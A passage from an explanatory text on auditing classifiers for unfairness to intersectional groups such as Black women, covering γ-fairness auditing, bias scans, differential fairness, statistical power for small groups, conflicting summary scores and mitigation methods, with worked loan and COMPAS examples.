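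accuracy = 0.5 + 2 × (group's share × gap)

The most unfair group of this kind therefore gives the most accurate rule.

At other approval rates, plain accuracy can mislead. In the loan table, predicting refusal for everyone is right 51.4% of the time, and so is predicting refusal only for Black women. The auditor can fix this by giving the two decisions different weights. Each refused applicant counts as +0.486, the overall approval rate, and each approved applicant as −0.514. For Black women the total is

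39 × 0.486 − 11 × 0.514 = 13.3

Dividing by 1,000 applicants gives their score of 0.0133. The audit then searches for the rule whose group has the largest total. Computer scientists call this cost-sensitive classification, and ordinary machine-learning methods can attempt it. A second search with the signs reversed looks for groups that the model favors.

Kearns and colleagues also proved the reverse, that an algorithm for auditing can be used for learning. If the yes-or-no labels in any data set are treated as a model's decisions, a good auditor will find a group whose membership predicts those labels better than chance. Finding a good rule when no rule fits the data perfectly is called agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it is hard in the worst case even for "and" rules and weighted rules. Under the same assumptions, therefore, no algorithm can find the unfair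 groups in every data set in a time that grows only moderately with the number of attributes.

This result concerns the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier. Logistic regression, neural networks and other common methods often learn accurate rules for problems that are hard in theory. Because the equivalence holds for each data set separately, a method that learns well on a bank's records can also audit them. Anyone can confirm by counting that a group it returns is treated unfairly, but if it returns none, the model may be fair or the method may have failed.

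### How a regression misses Black women

Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor in their experiments. It predicts the model's decisions from the protected attributes and flags everyone whose predicted rate is on one side of the overall rate.

The regression finds nothing in the cancellation table. Women and men have the same approval rate, as do Black and white applicants, and race is unrelated to sex among the applicants. The best-fitting line therefore has a slope of zero for both attributes and predicts 50% for everyone. Yet Black women are one of the groups the auditor is supposed to search, because a weighted rule can describe them with one point for being Black, one for being female and a cutoff of two.

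The same method does only a little better on the loan table. It predicts approval rates of 52% for white men, 48% for white women, 42% for Black men and 38% for Black women. The last three are below the overall rate of 48.6%, so the auditor flags everyone except white men as one group. That group's score is 0.0063, so the bank would pass with γ at 0.01, even though the score for Black women is 0.0133. The flagged group is also misleading, because the bank approves white women and Black men exactly as often as white men.

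Adding a term for being both Black and female would solve the problem in both tables. But with six attributes, there are 57 such terms for combinations of attributes, and the number roughly doubles with each further attribute.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* that any unfairness their auditor detects is "a lower bound" on the true amount. To see how much it might be missing, they ran an exhaustive check on crime data from 1,994 American communities. They used two protected attributes, the percentages of Black and white residents, and computed the false-positive score for 400 weighted rules. The highest score was 0.028 for a model with no fairness constraint. After they trained the model against the regression auditor, no rule scored above 0.0028, so the auditor had not missed a large disparity among those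 400. This was an easy case, since their main experiments on the same data used 18 protected attributes, too many for an exhaustive check.

### The bias scan

Zhang and Neill's bias scan, which AIF360 includes, compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. It tests whether the predictions are right for each group, not whether groups have equal approval rates. A bank that approves a smaller share of women than men can pass if it predicts the women's repayments correctly.

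The scan works with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Its null hypothesis is that the predicted odds are right for everyone. The alternative is that for one group S the true odds are q times the predicted odds, while the predictions for everyone else are right. If q is above 1, the model underestimates the group's chances, and if q is below 1, it overestimates them. The score for a group is

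score(S) = max over q of [log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − p̂ᵢ + q p̂ᵢ)]

Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, yᵢ is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 otherwise, and the sums are over the members of S. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the actual outcomes are with the best value of q than with the model's predictions.

Suppose a model gives each of 50 Black women a 40% chance of repaying, and 30 of them repay. The predicted odds are 0.67 and the observed odds 1.5, so the best q is 2.25. The score is

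30 × log 2.25 − 50 × log 1.5 = 4.1

which means that the outcomes are about 58 times as likely with the correction as without it. If there were only ten women and six repaid, q would be the same but the score would be 0.8, and the outcomes would be only about twice as likely.

The scan looks for a high-scoring group without scoring every group. It starts with one group and takes the attributes in random order. For each attribute, it drops the group's current restriction on that attribute, holds the others fixed and finds the set of values that gives the highest score. An attribute with five values has 31 possible sets, but a mathematical property of the score lets the scan put the values in order and check only a few of those sets. It goes through the attributes repeatedly until the score stops rising.

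Each step finds the best choice for one attribute, but the final group is not always the best overall. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance for everyone, while the true rates follow the pattern in the cancellation table. A scan that starts with the whole population gains nothing by restricting sex alone or race alone, so it stops there. If it starts with Black applicants, it finds the difference between Black men and Black women at the next step. Repeating the scan from several random starting groups therefore makes it more reliable.

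Zhang and Neill used artificial data with a known bias to compare the scan with lasso regression, a method that selects a small number of useful terms. The lasso was better at detecting bias concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes. When they spread the same bias over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%.

### False alarms among many groups

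Even a perfectly accurate model will seem biased against some groups by chance. An analyst who tested 728 groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would get about 36 on average.

Zhang and Neill deal with this by simulation. They generate new outcomes from the model's probabilities, so the model is correct for the simulated data, and run the whole scan on each simulated data set. If only 1% of these scans produce a top score as high as the real one, the real score is unlikely to be luck. They can also subtract a penalty for complicated descriptions, which favors groups that people can understand.

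Kearns and colleagues objected that searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). The simulations address much of the first objection because they repeat the search that produced the real result. The second objection is stronger. The highest score usually reflects chance as well as bias, so the scan tends to exaggerate the size of the bias. When Zhang and Neill checked their groups on data they had held back, the bias was in the same direction but smaller.

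They also applied the scan to 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data, after converting each risk score into a probability of reoffending. They found no significant bias by race alone. The scores underestimated the risk for defendants with more than five prior offenses, who reoffended 72% of the time against a predicted 60%, and overestimated it for those with none. After correcting for prior offenses, they found two more groups whose risk was mispredicted. Men under 25 reoffended more often than predicted (60% against 50%), while women who were charged with misdemeanors and had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 reoffended less often (21% against 38%).

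The finding about women fits ProPublica's observation that a high score overstated women's risk. But the five scores have nothing obvious in common that the others lack, and the scan probably picked them out partly because the women who had them happened to reoffend less. The simulations gave a p-value of 0.035 for this group of 202, which is weaker evidence than for the 1,101 young men. The absence of racial bias in the scan's results does not contradict ProPublica's main result, which was about false positive rates.

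### Two runs from the toolkit

One of AI Fairness 360's worked examples trains a new logistic regression on COMPAS data and scans its predictions for 1,584 people who were not in the training data. The attributes are sex, race, age, prior offenses and seriousness of the charge. With a small penalty for complicated descriptions, the scan names non-white women as the group whose risk the model overestimates most. Subtracting them from the total for all women gives the figures for white women:

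| | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 169 | 44% | 33% |
| White women | 143 | 32% | 36% |
| All women | 312 | 38% | 34% |

A test by sex alone would show that the model overestimated women's risk by about four percentage points. The model overestimated the risk for non-white women by more than ten points and slightly underestimated it for white women, though that underestimate could easily be chance. The scan's score is 3.3 for non-white women and 1.2 for all women. When searching for underestimates, the scan picks out non-white men under 25, who had a predicted rate of 57% and an actual rate of 68%.

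A second example uses the full data set for both training and testing, and sets no meaningful penalty. The group whose risk is most underestimated is now white women aged 25 to 45 charged with felonies. The model predicted that 38% of them would reoffend, and 54% did. A user who changed only the data split and the penalty could therefore report a different group. The five attributes define 1,323 possible groups, but neither example includes simulations to show how often chance would produce such scores. The examples show how to find a group to test further, but they do not establish that the model is biased against it.

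### Guarantees that depend on the data

Hsu and colleagues looked for kinds of data that an auditor could check both quickly and reliably. They assumed that the protected attributes are numbers that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that groups are defined by weighted rules whose boundary passes through the average person. For this case they gave the first efficient algorithm that provably finds a group close to the worst one. An auditor can test whether a data set has the properties the algorithm needs. If it does and the audit finds no significant harm, the auditor can certify the model as fair to those groups.

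The guarantee doesn't help much with groups such as Black women. Race and sex are categories and don't follow a normal distribution, and a boundary through the average of a normal distribution always puts exactly half the population in the group. Hsu and colleagues proved that if the boundary can move, allowing smaller groups, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, even one that reports only whether an unfair group exists. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve "learning with errors", the problem of distinguishing equations with a hidden solution and some added noise from purely random numbers. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

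*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that even in the favorable case, an efficient auditor can come within a fixed margin of the worst score but cannot make that margin shrink quickly as the number of attributes grows. When the worst score is very low, the auditor also cannot guarantee that it will find even a small fixed fraction of the unfairness.

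An outside auditor may face another obstacle, because the model's owner holds the decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies an auditor who has a pool of people's records but must ask the owner for the model's output on chosen cases. The paper also tracks whether a group does better or worse, which the absolute value in the γ measure hides.

### Exact search by optimization

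Němeček and colleagues accept that the search may take a long time in the worst case and use a mixed-integer optimization solver, which is software that finds the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each attribute value gets a variable that is 1 if the value is part of the group's description and 0 if it is not. Further constraints determine which people fit the description, and the solver maximizes the group's γ score. It can rule out many descriptions at once by showing that none of them could beat the best group found so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no group in the collection scores higher than the one it returns.

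They also proved that the group with the highest γ score is the one whose share of the approved differs most from its share of the refused. In the loan table, Black women are 2.3% of the approved applicants and 7.6% of the refused ones. The difference of 5.3 percentage points is their score divided by the product of the overall approval and refusal rates:

0.0133 / (0.486 × 0.514) = 0.053

This is often easier to explain to a bank than a score of 0.0133.

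Němeček and colleagues ran their experiments on five sets of Californian census data with 4 to 12 protected attributes. They audited the recorded outcomes, treating them as a perfect model's predictions. On samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the worst "and" group in every data set and proved that it was the worst. It found these groups within ten minutes, but sometimes needed more than five.

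Weighted rules were harder, and the solver did not always finish within its limit of almost three hours. It still consistently found groups with notably higher scores than those found by GerryFair, the software version of Kearns and colleagues' auditor. In some runs it started from GerryFair's answer, so it had little chance of doing worse. Even so, the improvement shows that GerryFair had missed groups that were treated more unfairly, and could therefore have classified a data set as γ-fair when it was not.

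"And" rules also produce more useful answers. In data on commuting times, the worst-treated group defined by an "and" rule was white women. The weighted rule for the same data had 18 coefficients, and few people could tell from it who was in the group.

Exact search needs categories, so someone must divide ages into bands, and the choice of bands can change which group comes out worst. Hsu and colleagues had also warned that rounding errors and search shortcuts may cause fast solvers to report wrongly that no solution exists. In an audit, that error would look like proof that the model is fair.

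A search that reliably finds the highest score will also find groups whose scores are high by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that as groups become finer, the uncertainty in each gap eventually exceeds the gap. Some groups are too small for any test to rule out chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit for different group sizes and refusal rates. For example, if a bank refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time, so even a 100% refusal rate for that group would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

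## Scoring many small groups, 2018 to 2026

The combined groups that single-attribute tests are most likely to miss are often the smallest, and researchers disagree about how much weight a fairness score should give them. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so a very small group hardly affects the result. Foulds, Islam and colleagues objected in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) that this neglects the minorities a fairness measure should protect most. They proposed a score that ignores group size, which makes it much more sensitive to chance.

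### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues call their measure differential fairness. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every possible decision and every pair of combined groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(decision | group i) / P(decision | group j) ≤ e^ε

A model's score is the smallest ε that makes this true, which is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups. Equal treatment gives 0. In the loan table, the bank approves 22% of Black women and 50% of each other combined group, so

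ε = ln(0.50 / 0.22) = 0.82

An impact ratio of exactly 0.80, the limit under the four-fifths rule, gives an ε of 0.22.

The definition covers refusals as well as approvals, which matters when nearly everyone gets the favorable decision. In the EEOC's arrest-record example, the acceptance rates pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio of rejection rates is 10 to 4, so ε is 0.92. Counting refusals can also exaggerate trivial differences. A bank that refused 3 in 1,000 members of one group and 1 in 1,000 of another would score 1.10, worse than the bank in the loan table.

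To show the effect of weighting by size, Foulds and colleagues imagine a model that gives the favorable decision to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Its ε is ln 8, or 2.08, whatever the minority's size. The weighted score γ is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and only 0.007 if it is 1%. A regulator who set a limit of 0.01 on γ would reject the model in the first case and accept it in the second, although it treated minority applicants equally badly in both.

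Differential fairness also needs fewer comparisons. The rate for any single-attribute group is an average of the rates for the combined groups within it, so a low ε across the combined groups guarantees an ε at least as low for each attribute separately. With six yes-or-no attributes, an auditor has to check only the 64 groups defined by all six, instead of all 728 groups defined by one or more of them. A low ε for each attribute doesn't guarantee a low ε across the combined groups. The loan table, for example, has an ε of 0.06 by sex and 0.21 by race, both within the four-fifths limit.

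The measure compares groups' outcomes without accounting for differences in their base rates. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in measured merit or risk often result from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions. For people who reject that assumption, they offer a version they call more politically conservative, which subtracts the ε of the recorded outcomes from the ε of the model's decisions. In the Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records, an ordinary classifier had an ε of 2.12, meaning that one combined group was about eight times as likely as another to get one of the two predictions. The recorded incomes already had an ε of about 1.91, so the classifier added only 0.21. Another version compares groups separately within each category of a variable that might explain the gap, such as the university department to which students apply.

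### How much of a gap is chance

Kearns and colleagues weighted by group size so that they could guarantee that a γ measured on a large enough sample is close to the true value for every group. Without the weight, the reliability of each rate depends on the number of people in that group. The 11 approvals among 50 Black women give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35% for the bank's underlying approval rate. If the rate for other groups really is 50%, ε could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.37. The bank fails the four-fifths rule at either end of that range, but the disparity is much smaller at the lower end.

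The uncertainty grows quickly as auditors add attributes. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) report in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* that the smallest group in the Adult data has 9,216 people when groups are defined by gender alone, 963 when nationality is added, and 5 when race is added too.

Scores based on the most extreme groups can also make a fair system look biased by chance. If a bank gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval and has 16 combined groups of 50 people each, the observed rate in a typical group will be about 7 points away from 50%, and the highest rate will exceed the lowest by about 25 points on average. Extreme rates of 62.5% and 37.5% give an ε of 0.51, more than twice the four-fifths limit. With only two groups of 50, the average gap would be 8 points, and with 64 groups it would be 33. Collecting more data reduces the gap slowly, and with 16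 groups of 500 people each it would still be about 8 points.

### Smoothing and correcting the scores

A group of three people whom the bank refuses has an approval rate of zero, which makes ε infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number α to the count of each decision before calculating the rates:

smoothed approval rate = (approvals + α) / (people + 2α)

With α at 1, the rate for the three refused applicants becomes 1/5, or 20%. The rate for the 50 Black women rises only from 22% to 23%, because real decisions far outnumber the invented ones. This is a simple form of Bayesian estimation, in which the analyst starts with a prior belief about a rate and revises it using the data.

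The prior in this formula is that approvals and refusals are equally likely. That suits a bank that approves half its applicants, but it can create a disparity at a bank that approves 5%. There, the three refused applicants would still have a smoothed approval rate of 20%, four times the rate of any large group, so the bank would appear to favor them. A larger α makes scores more stable but hides more real bias. With α at 10, the loan table's ε falls from 0.82 to 0.51.

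Another remedy corrects for chance, which tends to make groups look more different than they are. Kristian Lum and co-authors took up this problem in 2022. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the variance due to sampling. An analyst can estimate the sampling variance from the group sizes and subtract it. For the 16 equally treated groups of 50, this reduces the apparent spread to about zero on average. In the loan table, the standard deviation of the four approval rates falls only from 14.0 to 13.3 points, so sampling error explains little of that spread.

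The correction assumes that decisions about different people in a group are independent and that the analyst can estimate the sampling variance well, which is hard for very small groups. If a bank refuses all three members of a group, the usual formula puts the sampling variance of the group's rate at zero, even though the rate is very uncertain. The corrected figure also does not identify the group with the problem, because it describes the overall spread.

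### Borrowing strength from larger groups

An estimate for Black women can also draw on data on all women and all Black applicants, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds and colleagues do this with a hierarchical regression. It predicts each group's rate from its single attributes, but lets the estimate move further from that prediction the more data the group has. Christine Herlihy and co-authors proposed another such regression method in 2024.

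In the loan table, a regression on race and sex alone predicts an approval rate of 38% for Black women, but their observed rate is 22%. A simplified hierarchical model takes a weighted average of the two. The estimate is 26% if the analyst expects combined groups to differ from the regression's prediction by about 10 points, and 35% if the analyst expects a difference of about 3 points. The method is most accurate when the effects of race and sex simply add up, so it tends to underestimate bias that appears only in the combination. The hierarchical model can estimate from the data how far groups usually differ from the prediction, but it will still underestimate how unusual one group is when most of the others are ordinary.

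Foulds and colleagues compared how well several models predicted outcomes in each combined group on new data. With a tenth of the Adult training data, the average prediction loss was 0.458 for raw rates and 0.438 for the hierarchical model. With a tenth of the COMPAS training data, the hierarchical model reduced the loss only from 0.675 to 0.672, and a simpler Bayesian regression did worse than the raw rates, at 0.681. Borrowing strength therefore helps in some data sets, but the improvements here were small, and an analyst can't assume that a particular model will produce one.

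### Tests that adapt to group size

A fixed limit on the gap ignores group size, so it treats a gap among ten people the same as one among ten thousand. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a significance test that compares each group with everyone else, using counts of approvals and refusals inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which draws many plausible sets of rates from the data and a prior. The method then flags the group if the range containing 95% of the resulting gaps excludes zero.

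The bank approved only 11 Black women in the loan table, so the method would use the Bayesian calculation. The gap between their approval rate and everyone else's would probably be between 14 and 38 points, and the method would flag them. If the bank had approved two of only ten Black women, their approval rate would be about the same, but the range for the gap would include zero.

Ferrara and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, but their test never did. In the Adult data, their test also flagged a gap in a large group that the fixed limit had missed. The test's consistency does not show that it was right about the small group, since a test with too little data will consistently find nothing.

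The Bayesian version usually starts from a prior that treats all four combinations of group and decision alike, which can affect the result. If a bank refuses 30% of all applicants, the method flags a group of ten when the bank refuses six of them. A conventional two-sided test would not flag that group, because an exact calculation gives a 4.7% chance of six or more refusals and the test allows only 2.5% in each direction. The prior in effect adds one refusal and one approval to the group's record, and these added decisions narrow the range just enough to exclude zero.

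*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns these ranges into a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the range. For Black women in the loan table, it is about 14 points, half the observed gap. The other three groups don't differ significantly from everyone else and score zero, so the average for the whole table is about 3.5 points. Most random gaps score zero, but a user who sees only the average could easily miss how badly the bank treats one group. A zero can also mean either that the bank treats the group equally or that the group is too small to tell.

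### How large a gap must be

An auditor can work out before looking at the decisions which gaps a test is likely to find. To be detected 80% of the time, a true gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, and another 0.84 ensures that about four audits in five will exceed that mark. For a group of n people compared with a much larger population in which half the applicants get loans, the minimum detectable gap is roughly

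2.8 × 0.5 / √n = 1.4 / √n

An auditor who tests many groups needs stronger evidence of bias in each one, to limit the chance of a false alarm across all of them. A simple way to do this is to divide the 5% allowance for false alarms by the number of tests.

| People in the group | Minimum gap, one group tested | Minimum gap, 16 groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points | 60 points (impossible) |
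| 50 | 20 points | 27 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The 60-point figure is impossible because a group's approval rate can't be more than 50 points below 50%. The loan table's 28-point gap would be easy to detect if the auditor had planned to test only Black women, but barely large enough to detect if they were one of 16 groups tested.

Lopsided decisions make detection even harder. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if half of all applicants are refused, it takes nine refusals in a group of ten to show that the group is at a disadvantage. If 90% are refused, it takes a group of at least 35, even when every member is refused.

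*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested how group size affects the detection of bias in a 2026 experiment with artificial data. The model correctly identified 85% of the truly positive people in a large reference group and 70% in several small groups, a true gap of 15 points. The test detected this gap in 9% of cases when a small group had 5 truly positive members, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a related run, it also flagged about 7% of groups that had no gap. That is close to the 9% detection rate for the smallest groups, so a result for those groups was almost worthless. These counts leave out truly negative people, so the full groups must be larger. For example, if half of a group's loan applicants would repay, the group needs about 240 applicants to include 120 repayers.

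In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) calculated minimum detectable gaps for artificial medical records covering 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients for each. They measured the gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. When they grouped patients by race and insurance together, the largest gap averaged 0.70, more than for any single attribute. But the smallest of these groups had only about three patients with the disease, which put the minimum detectable gap at 1.02, above the maximum possible gap of 1. For age, the gap averaged 0.11, below the minimum detectable gap of 0.33, and was not significant for any disease. Roy and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the model was fair to patients of all ages.

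Their formula is a rough guide, because it treats both groups as if they were the size of the smaller one. For disability, the observed gap of 0.095 was well below the calculated minimum of 0.17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. Detection also depends on the test used. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), one test detected moderate differences between groups fairly often, while another almost never did with the same sample sizes.

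At least one company, Anterior, has used such calculations to limit what it concludes from its own audit. Its software helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the company accepted differences in error rates of up to 5 percentage points. It treated a comparison as evidence of no meaningful disparity only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting one, and called the others inconclusive. If the usual error rate were 10%, a group would need roughly 280 cases to meet that standard.

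### How the summary score changes the ranking

Even with exact rates for every group, someone choosing between two models has to decide which pattern of gaps is worse. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, divide this decision into three steps. The analyst chooses whether to compare groups with each other or with the average, how to combine the gaps into one number, and whether some gaps should count more than others. Most research on combined groups reports only the worst gap.

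Suppose the bank could replace the model in the loan table with a second one. The group sizes stay the same.

| Approval rates | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Second model | 60% | 56% | 40% | 36% |

The current model treats one group much worse than the other three, while the second has a wide gap by race and small gaps by sex. Five reasonable scores disagree about which is fairer:

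| Score (lower is fairer) | Current model | Second model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups | 28 points | 24 points | Second |
| Differential fairness, ε | 0.82 | 0.51 | Second |
| Sum of the gaps between all six pairs | 84 points | 88 points | Current |
| Pairs more than 10 points apart | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Current |
| Gap weighted by group size, γ | 0.013 | 0.025 | Current |

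Black women would do better under the second model, but Black men would do worse. The second model scores better on the largest gap and ε, which depend only on the extremes. The current model scores better on the sum and the count because it treats three of the four groups identically. It also scores better on the weighted measure, because the group it harms is only 5% of applicants, whereas the second model disadvantages all Black applicants, who are 15% of the total.

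Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals with seven ordinary models trained on the Adult data. They compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by race and sex. Each model was the fairest on at least one score. A support vector classifier had the smallest maximum gap but came last on every score that counted gaps above a limit. Some of the groups contain very few high earners, so chance may account for part of the disagreement.

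In a second exercise, where chance played no part, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of group rates and ranked them with different scores. With four groups, any two scores put roughly 87% to 94% of pairs of sets in the same order. With eight groups, the range was about 75% to 90%. The choice of score therefore tends to matter more as auditors add attributes.

They recommend choosing a score according to the harm at stake. Where a false positive could put someone in jail, they suggest counting only large gaps between groups, so that no group faces a much higher risk than another. For broad income inequality, they suggest adding up all the gaps. This advice is sensible, but a company that calculates several scores can publish only the one that favors its model. Naming the score before seeing the results, or publishing every group's rate and size alongside the score, would make that harder.

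### Which groups deserve a test

The Missouri judge in the DeGraffenreid case worried that combining attributes would create protected classes without limit. Statisticians face a similar problem. Each time an auditor splits a group, harm to some of its members becomes easier to see in principle, but there is less evidence about each new group. If the splitting continued until every group had one member, each approval rate would be either 0% or 100%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* credits Johannes Himmelreich and co-authors with formalizing this tension in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). According to Monnier and colleagues, that paper also sets out moral and methodological conditions for a good measure of fairness across combined groups.

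Foulds and colleagues want to protect every combination of the chosen attributes, so nobody needs to argue for a group before an auditor will look at it, as DeGraffenreid had to. But somebody still chooses the attributes and divides them into categories. In their Adult experiments, Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with people whose race was recorded as "other", because both categories had very few people. They did the same with Asian and Native American defendants in the COMPAS data. After this merging, a measure designed to protect small minorities could not be used to assess these groups separately.

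The alternative is to test only groups there is reason to worry about. Black women have a documented history of exclusion from jobs, and a model trained on past hiring decisions could easily reproduce it. There is no comparable reason to test left-handed people born in March, and each unnecessary test makes real bias harder to detect. However, this approach depends on what people already recognize as discrimination. A practical compromise is to test a short list of groups chosen in advance, search the other combinations separately, and check anything the search finds on new data.

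Equal rates may also be the wrong goal for some groups. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the measure, discusses Kong's argument that equalizing outcomes across combinations of attributes puts too little emphasis on structural oppression and may not go far enough to correct it. The formula for ε supports part of this objection, because it treats a gap that harms white men the same as an equal gap that harms Black women. Islam and colleagues broadly agree with Kong, but they defend equal outcomes as a starting point and leave further corrections to later work.

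When a group is too small for any statistical test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as how the procedure works, what information it uses and what the organization has done before. General Motors employed one Black woman in St. Louis before 1970. A layoff rate for her group would have been meaningless, but the company's hiring records and its rule against women on the assembly line would have been evidence of how it treated Black women.

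## Correcting the bias and what it costs, 2012 to 2026

A developer whose model treats one group worse than another can change the training data (pre-processing), the training method (in-processing), or the trained model's decisions (post-processing). Bellamy and colleagues point out that only post-processing works on a model the developer can run but not retrain. Each kind of correction can fail to help Black women if the developer applies it using only race or only sex.

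### Reweighing the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described reweighing in a 2012 paper. Every record in the training data gets a weight, so that some people count for more than one and others for less:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. If the cancellation table records a bank's 400 past loan decisions, the bank approved 60% of Black men and of white women, and 40% of Black women and of white men. Half the applicants are women, half of all applicants got loans, and approved women make up a quarter of the records, so the weight for an approved woman is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 1. All the other weights are also 1, whether the bank reweighs by sex or by race, so reweighing leaves the data unchanged.

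Reweighing by the combination does change them. Approved Black women are 10% of the records and refused Black women 15%, so their weights are

0.25 × 0.5 / 0.10 = 1.25

0.25 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 0.83

The 40 approvals now count as 50, and so do the 60 refusals. The same calculation brings the other three groups to 50%.

In the loan table, where only Black women do badly, reweighing by one attribute changes the data but mostly helps the wrong people:

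| Approval rates in the training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Reweighed by sex | 49% | 52% | 49% | 23% |
| Reweighed by race | 49% | 49% | 58% | 28% |
| Reweighed by race and sex | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Reweighing by race equalizes the averages for Black and white applicants, but largely by favoring Black men, who had no disadvantage. Reweighing by race and sex together counts each of the 11 approved Black women as 2.2 people. Such weights become unreliable in small groups. If there were ten Black women and the bank had approved one, her record would count almost five times. If it had approved none, the formula would divide by zero.

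Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal decisions. A model that relies on income will still approve a smaller share of Black women if they earn less than other applicants. New applicants may also differ from past ones. Amsterdam's welfare model showed new biases in a live pilot after the city had reweighed the training data.

### Training under a constraint

Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method, which Alekh Agarwal and co-authors published in 2018, puts a price on unfairness. The user says how far apart the groups' rates may be, and the method trains the model many times, adjusting the price after each round. With one constraint on approval rates, each round minimizes

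share of wrong decisions + λ × (men's approval rate − women's approval rate)

where λ is the current price. If 100 men and 100 women apply, one wrong decision adds 1/200 to this total. Approving a man adds λ/100, as much as 2λ wrong decisions, and approving a woman subtracts the same amount. At a λ of 0, the bank does best by approving everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. At a λ of 0.1, it does best with a cutoff of 60% for men and 40% for women.

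The weight λ affects training only through the penalty for each possible decision, so most ordinary learning algorithms can do the training. After each round, λ rises if the gap is still too wide and falls if it is within the limit. With more groups, each group has one weight for a rate that is too high and another for a rate that is too low. The weights depend exponentially on the violations added up over all the rounds, which is why the method is called exponentiated gradient.

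The method ends up with a mixture of the models it has trained and picks one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Fairlearn uses the protected attribute only in training, so the finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. Without it, the model has to approximate the two cutoffs from other facts about the applicant, such as occupation.

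A developer who constrained approval rates by race and by sex separately would again change nothing in the cancellation table, because it has no gap by race or by sex alone. The constraint has to cover the four groups that combine race and sex.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

The third method leaves the model's scores as they are and chooses a separate cutoff for each group. To achieve demographic parity, the bank lowers the women's cutoff or raises the men's until the approval rates match. Equalized odds is harder because moving a cutoff changes the true and false positive rates together. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to match both rates across groups, if necessary by making some decisions at random.

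The bank in the first section approved 80% of the repayers of each sex, but 30% of the men who would default and only 13% of the women. If the bank has only the model's yes-or-no answers to work with, it can't make its decisions about men any more accurate, so the method makes its decisions about women less accurate. It follows the model for 75% of the women, chosen at random, approves another 20% whatever the model predicts, and refuses the remaining 5%. For women, this gives

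true positive rate = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.80

false positive rate = 0.75 × 0.133 + 0.20 = 0.30

Both rates now equal the men's. The bank still lends to 32 women who repay, but it now lends to 18 who default instead of 8, and its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Most of this loss comes from requiring exact equality. If the bank allowed a gap of ten percentage points, it could follow the model for 92% of the women and approve the other 8%, and its accuracy would be 78%.

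### Which correction works best

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine of the original AI Fairness 360 corrections on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS data, averaging each result over 25 random splits. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness, but accuracy fell significantly. Among people near the cutoff, this method gives the favorable decision to those in the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one to the rest. The two methods designed for equalized odds changed very little. The improvements were more mixed on COMPAS, and reweighing helped least on German Credit, the smallest of the three data sets.

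Later tests were less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covered 17 methods and eight tasks. Fairness improved in only 46% of cases, and in 25% both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

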